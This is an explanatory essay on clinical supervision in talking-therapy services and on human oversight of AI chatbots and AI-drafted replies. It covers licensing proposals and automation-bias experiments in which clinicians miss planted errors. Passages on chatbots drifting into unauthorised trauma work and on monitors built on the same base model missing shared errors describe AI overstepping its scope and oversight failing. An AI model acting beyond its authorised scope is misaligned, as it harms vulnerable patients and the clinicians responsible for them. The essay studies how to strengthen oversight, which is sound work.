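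Suppose a man starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 18. Earlier patients who started with that score had usually fallen to about 13 by the fifth session, and very few scored above 19. If he scores 20 at that session, his therapist receives an alert. The alert shows only that he hasn't improved as similar patients usually have, so she has to find out why. She might ask him whether the therapy makes sense to him, whether he has been able to do the work between sessions, and whether something has happened at home. She might also check the diagnosis, take the case to her supervisor or offer a different treatment.

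A curve of expected progress can pick up patients whom a fixed threshold misses. Under the English rule of discussing everyone who scores 15 or more, a woman who has improved from 24 to 16 still takes up supervision time, while a woman who has been stuck at 12 since her first session does not unless she meets another criterion. A curve may reverse those priorities. But the curve is based on earlier patients, so if many of them received poor treatment, slow progress will look normal.

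Two trials in *Empirical research in clinical supervision* extended this feedback to supervisors, and neither found that it improved patients' outcomes. Davidson and colleagues (2017) gave one group of therapists and their supervisors feedback on patients' progress, with alerts when someone got worse. In the comparison group, only the therapists received feedback, without alerts. Patients in the comparison group finished less distressed, though they had also had more sessions. The trial had 41 patients and heavy dropout, so it can't show that alerts do harm. It also isn't evidence against feedback itself, because therapists in both groups received it. Grossl and colleagues (2014) compared feedback to therapist and supervisor with ordinary supervision in a trial of 138 patients. Patients' outcomes didn't differ significantly, though trainees in the feedback group liked their supervision better.

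Progress monitoring hasn't done much to reduce differences between therapists either. Delgadillo and colleagues (2022) combined six randomised trials and found that monitoring reduced the share of variance between therapists from 1.1% to 0.9%. This is an 18% relative reduction, but James and colleagues point out that it is small in absolute terms. They also doubt that trials are a good place to look for such differences, because trials often select their therapists.

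### Using the data in a failing service

James and colleagues worked with an English talking therapies service whose recovery rate had fallen below the national standard of 50%. An NHS team audited the service in January 2017, and senior managers then had to report progress every month for a year. The researchers compared three 18-month periods: a baseline, a period when managers led changes to improve outcomes across the service, and a period when practitioners received individual feedback on their results and practised specific skills. The main analysis followed 35 high-intensity therapists who worked there throughout, and more than 3,300 of their patients.

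More patients improved in each successive period, with the largest gain while managers were leading the changes. Individual feedback seems instead to have reduced the differences between practitioners. Compared with the second period, the share of variance between practitioners fell by more than 60% among the 35 therapists and by almost 50% across the whole staff, so patients' chances of improving depended less on which practitioner they saw.

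The service had no comparison group, and the audit followed an unusually bad spell, so some recovery was likely anyway. Staff also knew that national officials were watching. Even so, this case is closer than most trials to how a service would use outcome data. Besides the scores, which the service had been collecting even while its results were poor, managers had an analyst on staff, money for the work and an obligation to change something.

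Low-intensity practitioners have mixed feelings about being managed through data. For her doctoral thesis, *Processing People!*, Painter (2018) interviewed eight psychological wellbeing practitioners about case management supervision. She grouped their answers under the themes "Part of the IAPT Machine", "Pitfalls of CMS" and "Serving a Purpose". They had struggled with this kind of supervision but could see its purpose in a large service. Eight interviews can't show how common these views are, and Painter is openly critical of the programme. But the complaint about the machine deserves managers' attention, because a practitioner who thinks weekly supervision exists to keep patients moving may report the scores correctly and keep her doubts to herself.

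### Oversight, information or a changed plan

A supervisor might help patients just by watching the therapist, by teaching the therapist, by providing information the therapist lacks, or by getting a failing treatment changed. Few studies separate these effects. In collaborative care, for example, patients get a care manager, regular scores and a psychiatrist's advice on medication all at once. If they do better than patients in ordinary general practice, it is unclear how much the weekly caseload review contributed.

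The evidence that watching alone helps is weak, since Finn's team found no clear benefit when they added it to existing supervision. The evidence for information alone is not much stronger, given the two trials that sent scores to supervisors. Case review most plausibly helps by changing the treatment plan, since a patient can hardly benefit from a discussion that leaves her treatment as it was. This explanation has little support beyond its plausibility, though, and Andersson's result counts somewhat against it. A better trial would give every therapist the same scores, randomise whether a supervisor reviewed the patients who were off track, and record each change of treatment that followed.

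Average symptom scores are also a poor measure of some of what supervisors do. If a supervisor noticed an unsafe plan and prevented one overdose among a thousand patients, families and courts would rightly care, but none of the trials above could have detected it. *Beyond the “Acid Test”* argues that researchers have lost confidence in supervision because they put too much weight on clinical outcomes when judging it. This is a fair reason for services to count near misses and dangerous errors as well as symptoms, but they still have to show that supervision catches such errors.

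### AI that rates sessions for supervisors

Supervisors seldom hear much of what therapists say to patients, because listening to recordings takes more time than most services have. Software can now transcribe and rate sessions. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 sources on this and related uses of AI. It found some evidence that the software's ratings resemble human ones, less evidence that receiving them helps therapists improve, and none that isolates a benefit to clients.

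Software's agreement with human raters is moderate to good on narrow tasks. In a study by Lubbe and colleagues, software's ratings of therapists' empathy correlated with people's ratings at 0.60, so the two shared a little over a third of their variation. When Hammerfald and colleagues had software identify basic counselling skills, its agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough to help a supervisor choose which recordings to listen to, but it would be a poor basis for failing a trainee.

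Tanana and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on learning. They had 151 people who weren't therapists practise counselling with a chatbot that played the client, and randomly assigned them to receive automatic feedback or none. Those who received feedback used 91% more reflections, which are statements that restate what the client seems to mean, and still used 76% more after the feedback stopped. Software counted the reflections, and no real client was involved. In Young and colleagues' study of actual trainees, CBT skills improved more with AI feedback than in earlier cohorts without it. However, AI both gave the feedback and scored the trainees' skills, so some trainees may have learned how to score well with the program rather than how to treat a patient.

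There is even less evidence about effects on clients. Sheperis and colleagues reported that depression and anxiety fell among clients of a university clinic that used AI-supported supervision, but those clients were also receiving therapy from human therapists with human supervisors. Kuo, Tanana and colleagues used the words spoken in one session to predict the client's symptom score at the next, and their predictions accounted for 7% of the variation in scores. A supervisor who relied on these predictions would miss many clients who were about to get worse.

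Imel and colleagues tested software for a use that may matter more for safety, searching crisis calls for signs that the counsellor had assessed the risk of suicide. A supervisor with hundreds of calls to check could start with those in which the software found no assessment. But da Silva and colleagues caution that detecting an assessment is different from judging whether it was adequate. A counsellor who asks "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" and moves on has technically asked, so supervisors also need to listen to some of the calls in which the software did find an assessment.

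## Where an AI resembles a supervised clinician and where it does not

Health services already supervise people who do useful work but aren't ready to do it alone, and they could try supervising AI in the same way. *AI-PACE* (2026), a framework for teaching doctors to work with AI, recommends that clinicians assess an AI's output as they would a junior colleague's work.

The argument has three premises: a service can delegate work within a defined scope, a junior clinician can show competence one task at a time, and a senior can review enough of the junior's work to answer for the result. All three are reasonable for a psychological wellbeing practitioner, who offers guided self-help, passes assessments in it and discusses her caseload every week.

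Services can define a scope for AI too. Grow Therapy, for example, instructs its coach not to diagnose or to guide trauma work. But such instructions only make a language model less likely to leave its scope. A client rehearsing a difficult conversation with her manager may mention that he once assaulted her, and the software may move into trauma work that nobody authorised. Patients may also treat the software as more than its makers intended. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* warns that vulnerable users may grant a bot some of the authority they would grant a therapist, and that this gives it the power to harm.

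An exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a trainee clinician. A trainee who passes an exam on suicide risk has probably also learned things the exam didn't cover, such as when to stop asking questions and call someone. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that strong benchmark scores may not carry over to safe performance in clinical work. They sort medical language models into four levels: tools that give information, tools that summarise it, tools that support decisions, and agents that act under supervision. The evidence a developer needs depends on the level, so a program that explains panic attacks needs less evidence than one that decides who gets a call the same day.

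Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit*, compare AI to a GPS, a fallible but useful source of information for the driver. The comparison suits software that suggests a treatment to a psychologist, who can ignore it, but not a chatbot that replies to a patient at midnight, because no psychologist is there to assess the reply before the patient reads it.

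### Levels and licences

Olle ten Cate, who developed the entrustment scale for trainees, has helped to adapt it for software. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which he wrote with Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, proposes judging an AI tool on its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles) before deciding how much to trust it with a task. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with five levels of permitted use, plus a level 0 for functions that nobody should currently hand over to AI, such as unreviewed decisions about admissions. It ranks functions by the damage an unreviewed error would do, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

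Both papers are about medical education, but ranking AI systems by the damage they could do makes sense in a clinic too. A simple program that sorts referrals may need closer supervision than an advanced one that drafts relaxation exercises. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to patient care, and argues that an AI should gain authority only as evidence accumulates, and only for defined uses under continued supervision.

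Other authors want to license the software. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, by Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, compares autonomous AI with nurse practitioners, and one of the models it discusses is direct physician oversight under a "supervisory protocol". *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), later developed the idea into a full licensing system. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI would first pass technical tests and then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", in an accredited centre. Its licence would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Hospitals could grant narrower privileges and withdraw them. A board would require new tests every year, and could put a model on probation, demand changes or revoke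 its licence.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a related proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence, which would expire after a year or two, might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. For psychotherapy, the supervised period would matter far more than the examination, which can't show how the AI would treat a frightened patient.

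Some draft laws would treat AI less cautiously than supervisors usually treat trainees. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for American state legislators, would allow a category of "fully autonomous" AI to diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision of each case. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would give developers a licensing decision within 90 days of a complete application. In its main version, a board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do. By contrast, a trainee's supervisor can usually restrict her immediately but must collect evidence before giving her more freedom.

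In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the flexibility of Bressman's proposal but note that medical boards may lack the expertise to assess AI and that nobody has settled who would be liable for its errors. It is also unclear exactly what a board would license, although CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* reports that under Bressman's proposal the licence would go to the base model. But two companies can give the same base model very different instructions, so one chatbot may ask about suicide while the other changes the subject. Bergman, in criticising a federal review scheme, points out that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model. The local privileges in Bressman's proposal would help only if hospitals test the finished product.

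### Reporting doubts

Supervision depends heavily on what the supervisee volunteers. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, lists presenting results honestly, admitting mistakes and knowing when to seek help among the grounds for trusting a trainee. A trainee therapist might tell her supervisor that a patient's scores are improving but that he gave away his dog last week and she keeps thinking about it.

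A language model does not do this reliably. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* explains that models usually present their answers as definitive recommendations, however uncertain they are internally. In the same conversation about the dog, a chatbot might praise the patient for finding it a good home. Developers can program the chatbot to alert a clinician when a patient mentions giving away possessions, but they have to think of that sign in advance. They can also ask the model to rate its own confidence, but someone has to check whether low ratings correspond to bad replies.

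Therapists sometimes hide their doubts from supervisors for fear of looking incompetent. A chatbot has no career to protect, and its mistakes stay in the transcript whether or not anyone flags them. But the assumption that a supervisee will ask for help when it's needed is unreliable for human staff and mostly false for language models, so a supervisor of AI can't wait for it to ask.

### Learning from correction

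Patil and colleagues accept the comparison with trainees up to a point. They argue that trust in a trainee grows because she learns from supervision and is morally accountable for what she does, and that neither is true of an AI system.

Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks every night whether he might have run someone over on the way home. A trainee kindly tells him that he hasn't. Her supervisor explains that the relief won't last and that repeated reassurance will strengthen the compulsion. If the trainee understands this, she will also respond differently to a woman who keeps asking whether a mole is cancerous.

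A chatbot may follow a correction for the rest of that conversation, but it will usually make the same mistake with the next patient unless the developer changes its instructions or retrains it. The supervisor therefore has to persuade the developer to make a change, which may have side effects. An instruction to stop reassuring people about car accidents may do nothing for a woman who keeps seeking reassurance about a mole. A broad instruction to avoid reassurance may make the chatbot cold towards a widow who wonders whether she should have called the ambulance sooner. Someone has to test the new instruction on many different conversations before the chatbot uses it with patients.

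An update to the underlying model can also undo earlier corrections. Patil and colleagues warn that an AI system may unexpectedly get worse after an update, and advise medical schools to record the model, date, settings and prompts they use. An employer can rely on last year's assessment of a psychologist because she doesn't become a different practitioner overnight, but a chatbot can change while keeping its name and appearance. The yearly tests in Bressman's proposal would come too late if the developer replaced the model between tests. It would be safer to require a new test after every significant change, and to supervise the system as closely as at the start until the results are in.

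### Sanctions

A therapist who ignores a warning can lose her job or licence. This protects later patients, and fear of it may make her more careful when nobody is watching. Withdrawing a chatbot also protects later patients, but no threat will make the software more careful. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that such technology has neither free will nor obligations. Any deterrent has to act on the company, through lost income, lawsuits or bad publicity.

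Suspending an AI is a bigger decision than suspending a clinician when one model serves every patient. A service with 40 therapists can suspend one and share out her patients. If a service's only chatbot starts giving bad advice about self-harm, suspending it removes that support from everyone at once, including people who rely on it every night. Managers may hesitate for that reason, so they need a fallback before launch, such as an earlier version they have already tested or enough staff to contact the patients at greatest risk.

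### Caseload and shared errors

Weekly review is barely manageable when a practitioner has about 60 patients, and a language model's caseload can grow far beyond that. Reviewing Grow Therapy's roughly 350,000 coaching conversations, even at three minutes each, would take one person about 17,500 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

The main practical dispute about the junior-colleague analogy is how much of the AI's work clinicians should review. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* proposes that a licensed professional oversee or review every AI interaction about mental health. Bergman objects that using AI to stretch existing clinicians can't close a large shortage, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can treat. Full review would use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save, but without it, a service can't claim that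 a senior colleague checks all the work.

A high volume of conversations also changes how errors spread. Suppose 100 therapists have 50 patients each, and 100 of the 5,000 patients mention taking extra tablets to sleep. If one therapist in 20 tends to miss this, about five of those patients won't be asked the right question. If all 5,000 patients instead used the same chatbot, and it was instructed to treat any mention of sleep as ordinary insomnia, all 100 might get advice about screens at bedtime. This could happen even if the chatbot were better than the therapists at most other things.

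*The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from general healthcare in which a widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers had used past spending as a measure of need, and Black patients had had less access to care. A prejudiced clinician can seriously harm only the patients she sees, whereas this design choice affected patients wherever the algorithm was used.

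A second AI may not catch the first one's mistake. If a service builds its chatbot and its monitoring software on the same base model, both may treat a patient's extra tablets as a sleep problem. Two human reviewers can also miss the same problem, especially if they trained together, but a service can choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

### Mistakes a supervisor would not expect

An experienced supervisor knows what mistakes trainees make because she once made them herself. Many individual AI errors resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement, as Rittenberg and colleagues think, but they can occur in strange combinations. A chatbot may explain exposure therapy correctly and then, when a client with social anxiety asks for help with her diary, help her cancel every event she is afraid of. A supervisor who heard a trainee give the same explanation would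 probably not think to check how the trainee had helped with the diary.

Consistency is another difference. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* notes that the same input may produce different outputs. A supervisor who tries a worrying message once and gets a sensible answer learns little about what the next patient will see. She needs to repeat the test many times, using the words patients might use at three in the morning.

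### What supervisors of AI gain

The comparison sometimes favours AI. A human therapist's supervisor usually hears a selective account of the session, whereas a chatbot can leave a transcript of everything it wrote. Software can screen every conversation, so quiet patients don't depend on a worker remembering to mention them. Screening depends on how well problems are defined, but once reviewers find a new kind of problem, they can search all old transcripts for it.

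Developers can also test a chatbot's response to the same suicidal message a thousand times before any patient uses it, which nobody would ask of a trainee. If somebody notices an error and developers find a good correction, the correction can reach every later conversation at once, just as the error would have. In the example of the sleeping tablets, one tested change could help all 100 patients, whereas a manager of human staff would have to find and retrain the therapists who had missed the problem.

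Some writers doubt that human supervision improves an AI's work. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion piece posted on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, disputes the view that doctors assisted by AI will provide the best care. If software were better than its supervisor at a task, the supervisor might replace good answers with worse ones. This may happen first in tasks with a clear right answer. Psychotherapy rarely has one, so it would be hard to show that a chatbot was right and its supervisor wrong.

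### Blame without control

A darker explanation for keeping a clinician in charge is that someone has to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people may blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system she had little control over. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology by absorbing the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

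One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored recurring faults and that designers had left the operators to guess at something the automated system could detect.

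Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, see the same danger in medicine. A clinician who can only accept or reject a recommendation may not know what data the developers trained the model on, or which patients it works badly for. In England, an injured patient will usually find it easier to sue the clinician and their employer than to prove a defect in the software. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares his own potential liability as a competing interest.

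Psychiatrists expect this too. One participant in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a colleague relied on a machine to monitor a patient who then died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Researchers also tend to think the clinician should be responsible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 13 that left responsibility with the clinician and only two that drew attention to the growing influence of vendors, developers and workflow designers. Bressman's licensing scheme would shift liability towards developers as software became more autonomous, but would leave it with the supervising clinician and her institution for higher-risk functions, where she most needs real control.

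The best reply is that it is fair to hold reviewers accountable when they have enough time, information and authority to refuse. Lawton and colleagues accept much of this. They think clinicians should be more comfortable with liability for decisions in which the clinicians have "genuine understanding and agency". They also suggest that AI could show the likely effects of several treatments instead of recommending one. Patients also need someone to answer to them. A clinician who knows she will be accountable has a reason to reject a bad system before it harms anyone.

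A psychiatrist who must approve 200 draft replies in a four-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If she sees only the patient's latest message and can't pause the chatbot without a manager's consent, her approval is close to a formality. She could fairly be held responsible for what she approved if she had 20 drafts, full transcripts, the power to switch the chatbot off and her employer's support when she refused. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for ignoring an accurate tool, so she may worry about blame whichever way she decides.

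*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues for layered accountability, because making psychiatrists fully liable lets developers and institutions pass on risks they control. If the psychiatrist had time to read a dangerous draft but approved it unread, she should answer for that. If her employer set the quota of 200, it should answer for the quota. If the developer changed the model overnight without telling either of them, she could hardly have known that the previous day's checks no longer applied.

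## Experiments on clinicians who check AI output

A psychiatrist deserves blame for approving a dangerous draft only if a careful reader would have noticed the danger. Experiments suggest that many careful readers would miss it. Clinicians can overlook serious errors in AI output even when their only task is to check it, and still feel confident afterwards.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A clinician makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error when she fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, she makes an omission error if she approves bedtime advice for a woman who is taking extra tablets and does nothing about the tablets because the software didn't flag them.

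### Watching for rare faults

Psychologists studied the difficulty of watching for rare events long before clinicians supervised chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth's 1950 work for a half-hour limit on attention that applies even to highly motivated people. Scult and colleagues invoke the same limit. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, which is another unlikely fault.

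This is a good description of a clinician watching live chatbot conversations, nearly all of them uneventful. It fits the reading of drafts less well, because each draft calls for a decision, but a clinician can still click "approve" without much thought. Bainbridge observed a similar problem with keeping a log, a traditional way to hold operators' attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

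Bainbridge argues more broadly, about industrial plants and aircraft, that automation leaves people with work they are badly placed to do. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave them the tasks that couldn't be automated. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, but operators lose skill through lack of practice. They also lack a feel for what has been happening, which operators who ran a plant by hand might come in up to half an hour early to get. Similarly, a therapist who takes over a chatbot conversation after an alert has to read back through it while a distressed patient waits.

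Some medical evidence suggests that clinicians may lose skill after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun to use AI routinely. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop.

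### Eighteen drafts, four with errors

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help doctors with patients' messages, often by drafting replies for them to edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of prior review works. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

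- The draft misspelt the name of a medicine.
- It gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- It overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- It treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed what was missing from the reply about the child, although the message described textbook signs.

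Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A service that counts edits as proof of checking would record those physicians as having checked the draft.

The physicians' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that a run of good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

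The sample was small, and all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so some might have missed the same signs when writing their own replies. Even so, if a clinic's software produced nine dangerous drafts in a month and its doctors missed two thirds of them, six patients would receive dangerous advice with a doctor's approval. Review would still be worth doing because it would stop the other three drafts.

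### Wrong advice for trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

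Physicians who were offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

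Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it didn't solve the problem. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between getting bad advice and getting good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

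Doctors can also underuse good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A reviewer who simply distrusts AI would avoid some commission errors but also reject many good suggestions.

### Few tests with psychiatrists or therapists

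Researchers seem to have run few experiments on clinicians who check AI output in mental health. Even *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review written for psychologists, takes its main example of automation bias from a trial of physicians.

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read clinical notes about a hypothetical patient with major depression, together with a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told some of them that AI had produced this material and others that a psychiatrist had. Some of the material was wrong. The psychiatrists rated the summaries less favourably if they believed AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct, so this scepticism doesn't protect patients much. The ratings don't show whether a psychiatrist would have corrected a mistake before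 treating anyone.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in written cases, with or without a software recommendation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with a panel of expert psychopharmacologists.

Neither experiment had a therapist check a chatbot's reply to a patient, which is the task that prior review of therapeutic conversation depends on. The miss rates from general medicine are therefore still the closest evidence available. Therapists might do better because they are trained to notice what a patient leaves unsaid, or worse because a poor reply in therapy is often harder to recognise than a misspelt drug name.

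### When people and AI decide together

Bainbridge saw a contradiction in asking people to check a machine installed because it did the job better than they could. Later experiments have measured how well people and AI perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

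The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments in the review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so the people made the AI's answers worse. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

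If that is right, an experienced therapist should improve the work of a chatbot less capable than she is. A doctor with little psychiatric training might, on average, worsen the replies of a system more capable than he is. His checks could still be worthwhile if they prevented a rare disaster, though average scores would hardly reflect that.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the problem might be fading. An October 2026 update found the old pattern again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, select and analyse experiments with generative AI, and 420 papers were included. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

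The update also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, the results varied widely, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. It found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this finding is exploratory. In a clinic, software might assemble a patient's history while a clinician asks about suicide, instead of the clinician approving the software's account of both.

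### Judging first

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians saw the opinion of a GPT model customised for collaboration either before or after forming their own. Forming an opinion first should make it easier to disagree with the AI. Both groups diagnosed more accurately than clinicians with conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI's opinion came first and 6.8 when it came second. The three-point difference between them could easily be chance (P = 0.22).

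Judging first therefore didn't improve diagnostic scores in this trial. The scores covered diagnosis as a whole, so the trial doesn't show whether judging first helps clinicians reject bad advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed work on to the other. The clinician's own assessment may matter more than whether it comes before the AI's output.

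For a service that uses AI to draft replies, full independent judgement would mean writing every reply twice, which would cancel the time saved. A quicker version would ask the reviewer to note the main concern in the patient's message before she can open the draft. A reviewer who had just typed "extra tablets, which ones?" would be less likely to approve a draft giving advice about screens at bedtime. Services could easily test this, and should do so before relying on it.

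### Flags and explanations

The most promising result comes from warning clinicians which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

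Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues improved performance, not just confidence, but the trial didn't isolate error detection, so some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting the correct recommendations more. It is also unclear which cue helped. Each rating applied to a whole recommendation, so the trial is only indirect evidence for highlighting doubtful sentences in a long reply. If the three rating models tend to miss the same errors as the first model, a green light could make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

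Explaining an AI's output may not help clinicians catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, which would make clinicians more confident without helping them detect errors.

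The wording of AI advice also matters, according to one of the few experiments set in mental health. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical help and the police for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. But if flags are easy to ignore, clinicians may also ignore correct ones.

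### Planted errors and feedback

A service could put known errors into a reviewer's queue and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. None of the clinical experiments above tested this. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would distrust the system and have the extra work of checking it. But some loss of trust might do no harm where 90% of reviewers trust drafts they are failing to check.

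The best argument for planted errors is that reviewers could learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People and AI together tended to do better in those conditions. The difference was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. Without feedback, people and AI together then did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, they did 0.30 better, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

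No experiment in the set randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain this. The idea would still suit psychotherapy, because therapists seldom find out whether a particular sentence helped or harmed, and Berger and colleagues note that people struggle to learn from delayed or unclear feedback. With a planted error, someone has decided the right answer in advance and can give it to the reviewer within minutes. A trial would need to test whether this helps reviewers find errors that nobody planted.

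### A second reader

The best evidence on sharing the work between readers comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which radiologists read the mammograms of 105,934 women either with AI support or by standard double reading. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with double reading, and AI support cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial clearly showed better detection, but it didn't test whether a second person catches an AI's mistakes.

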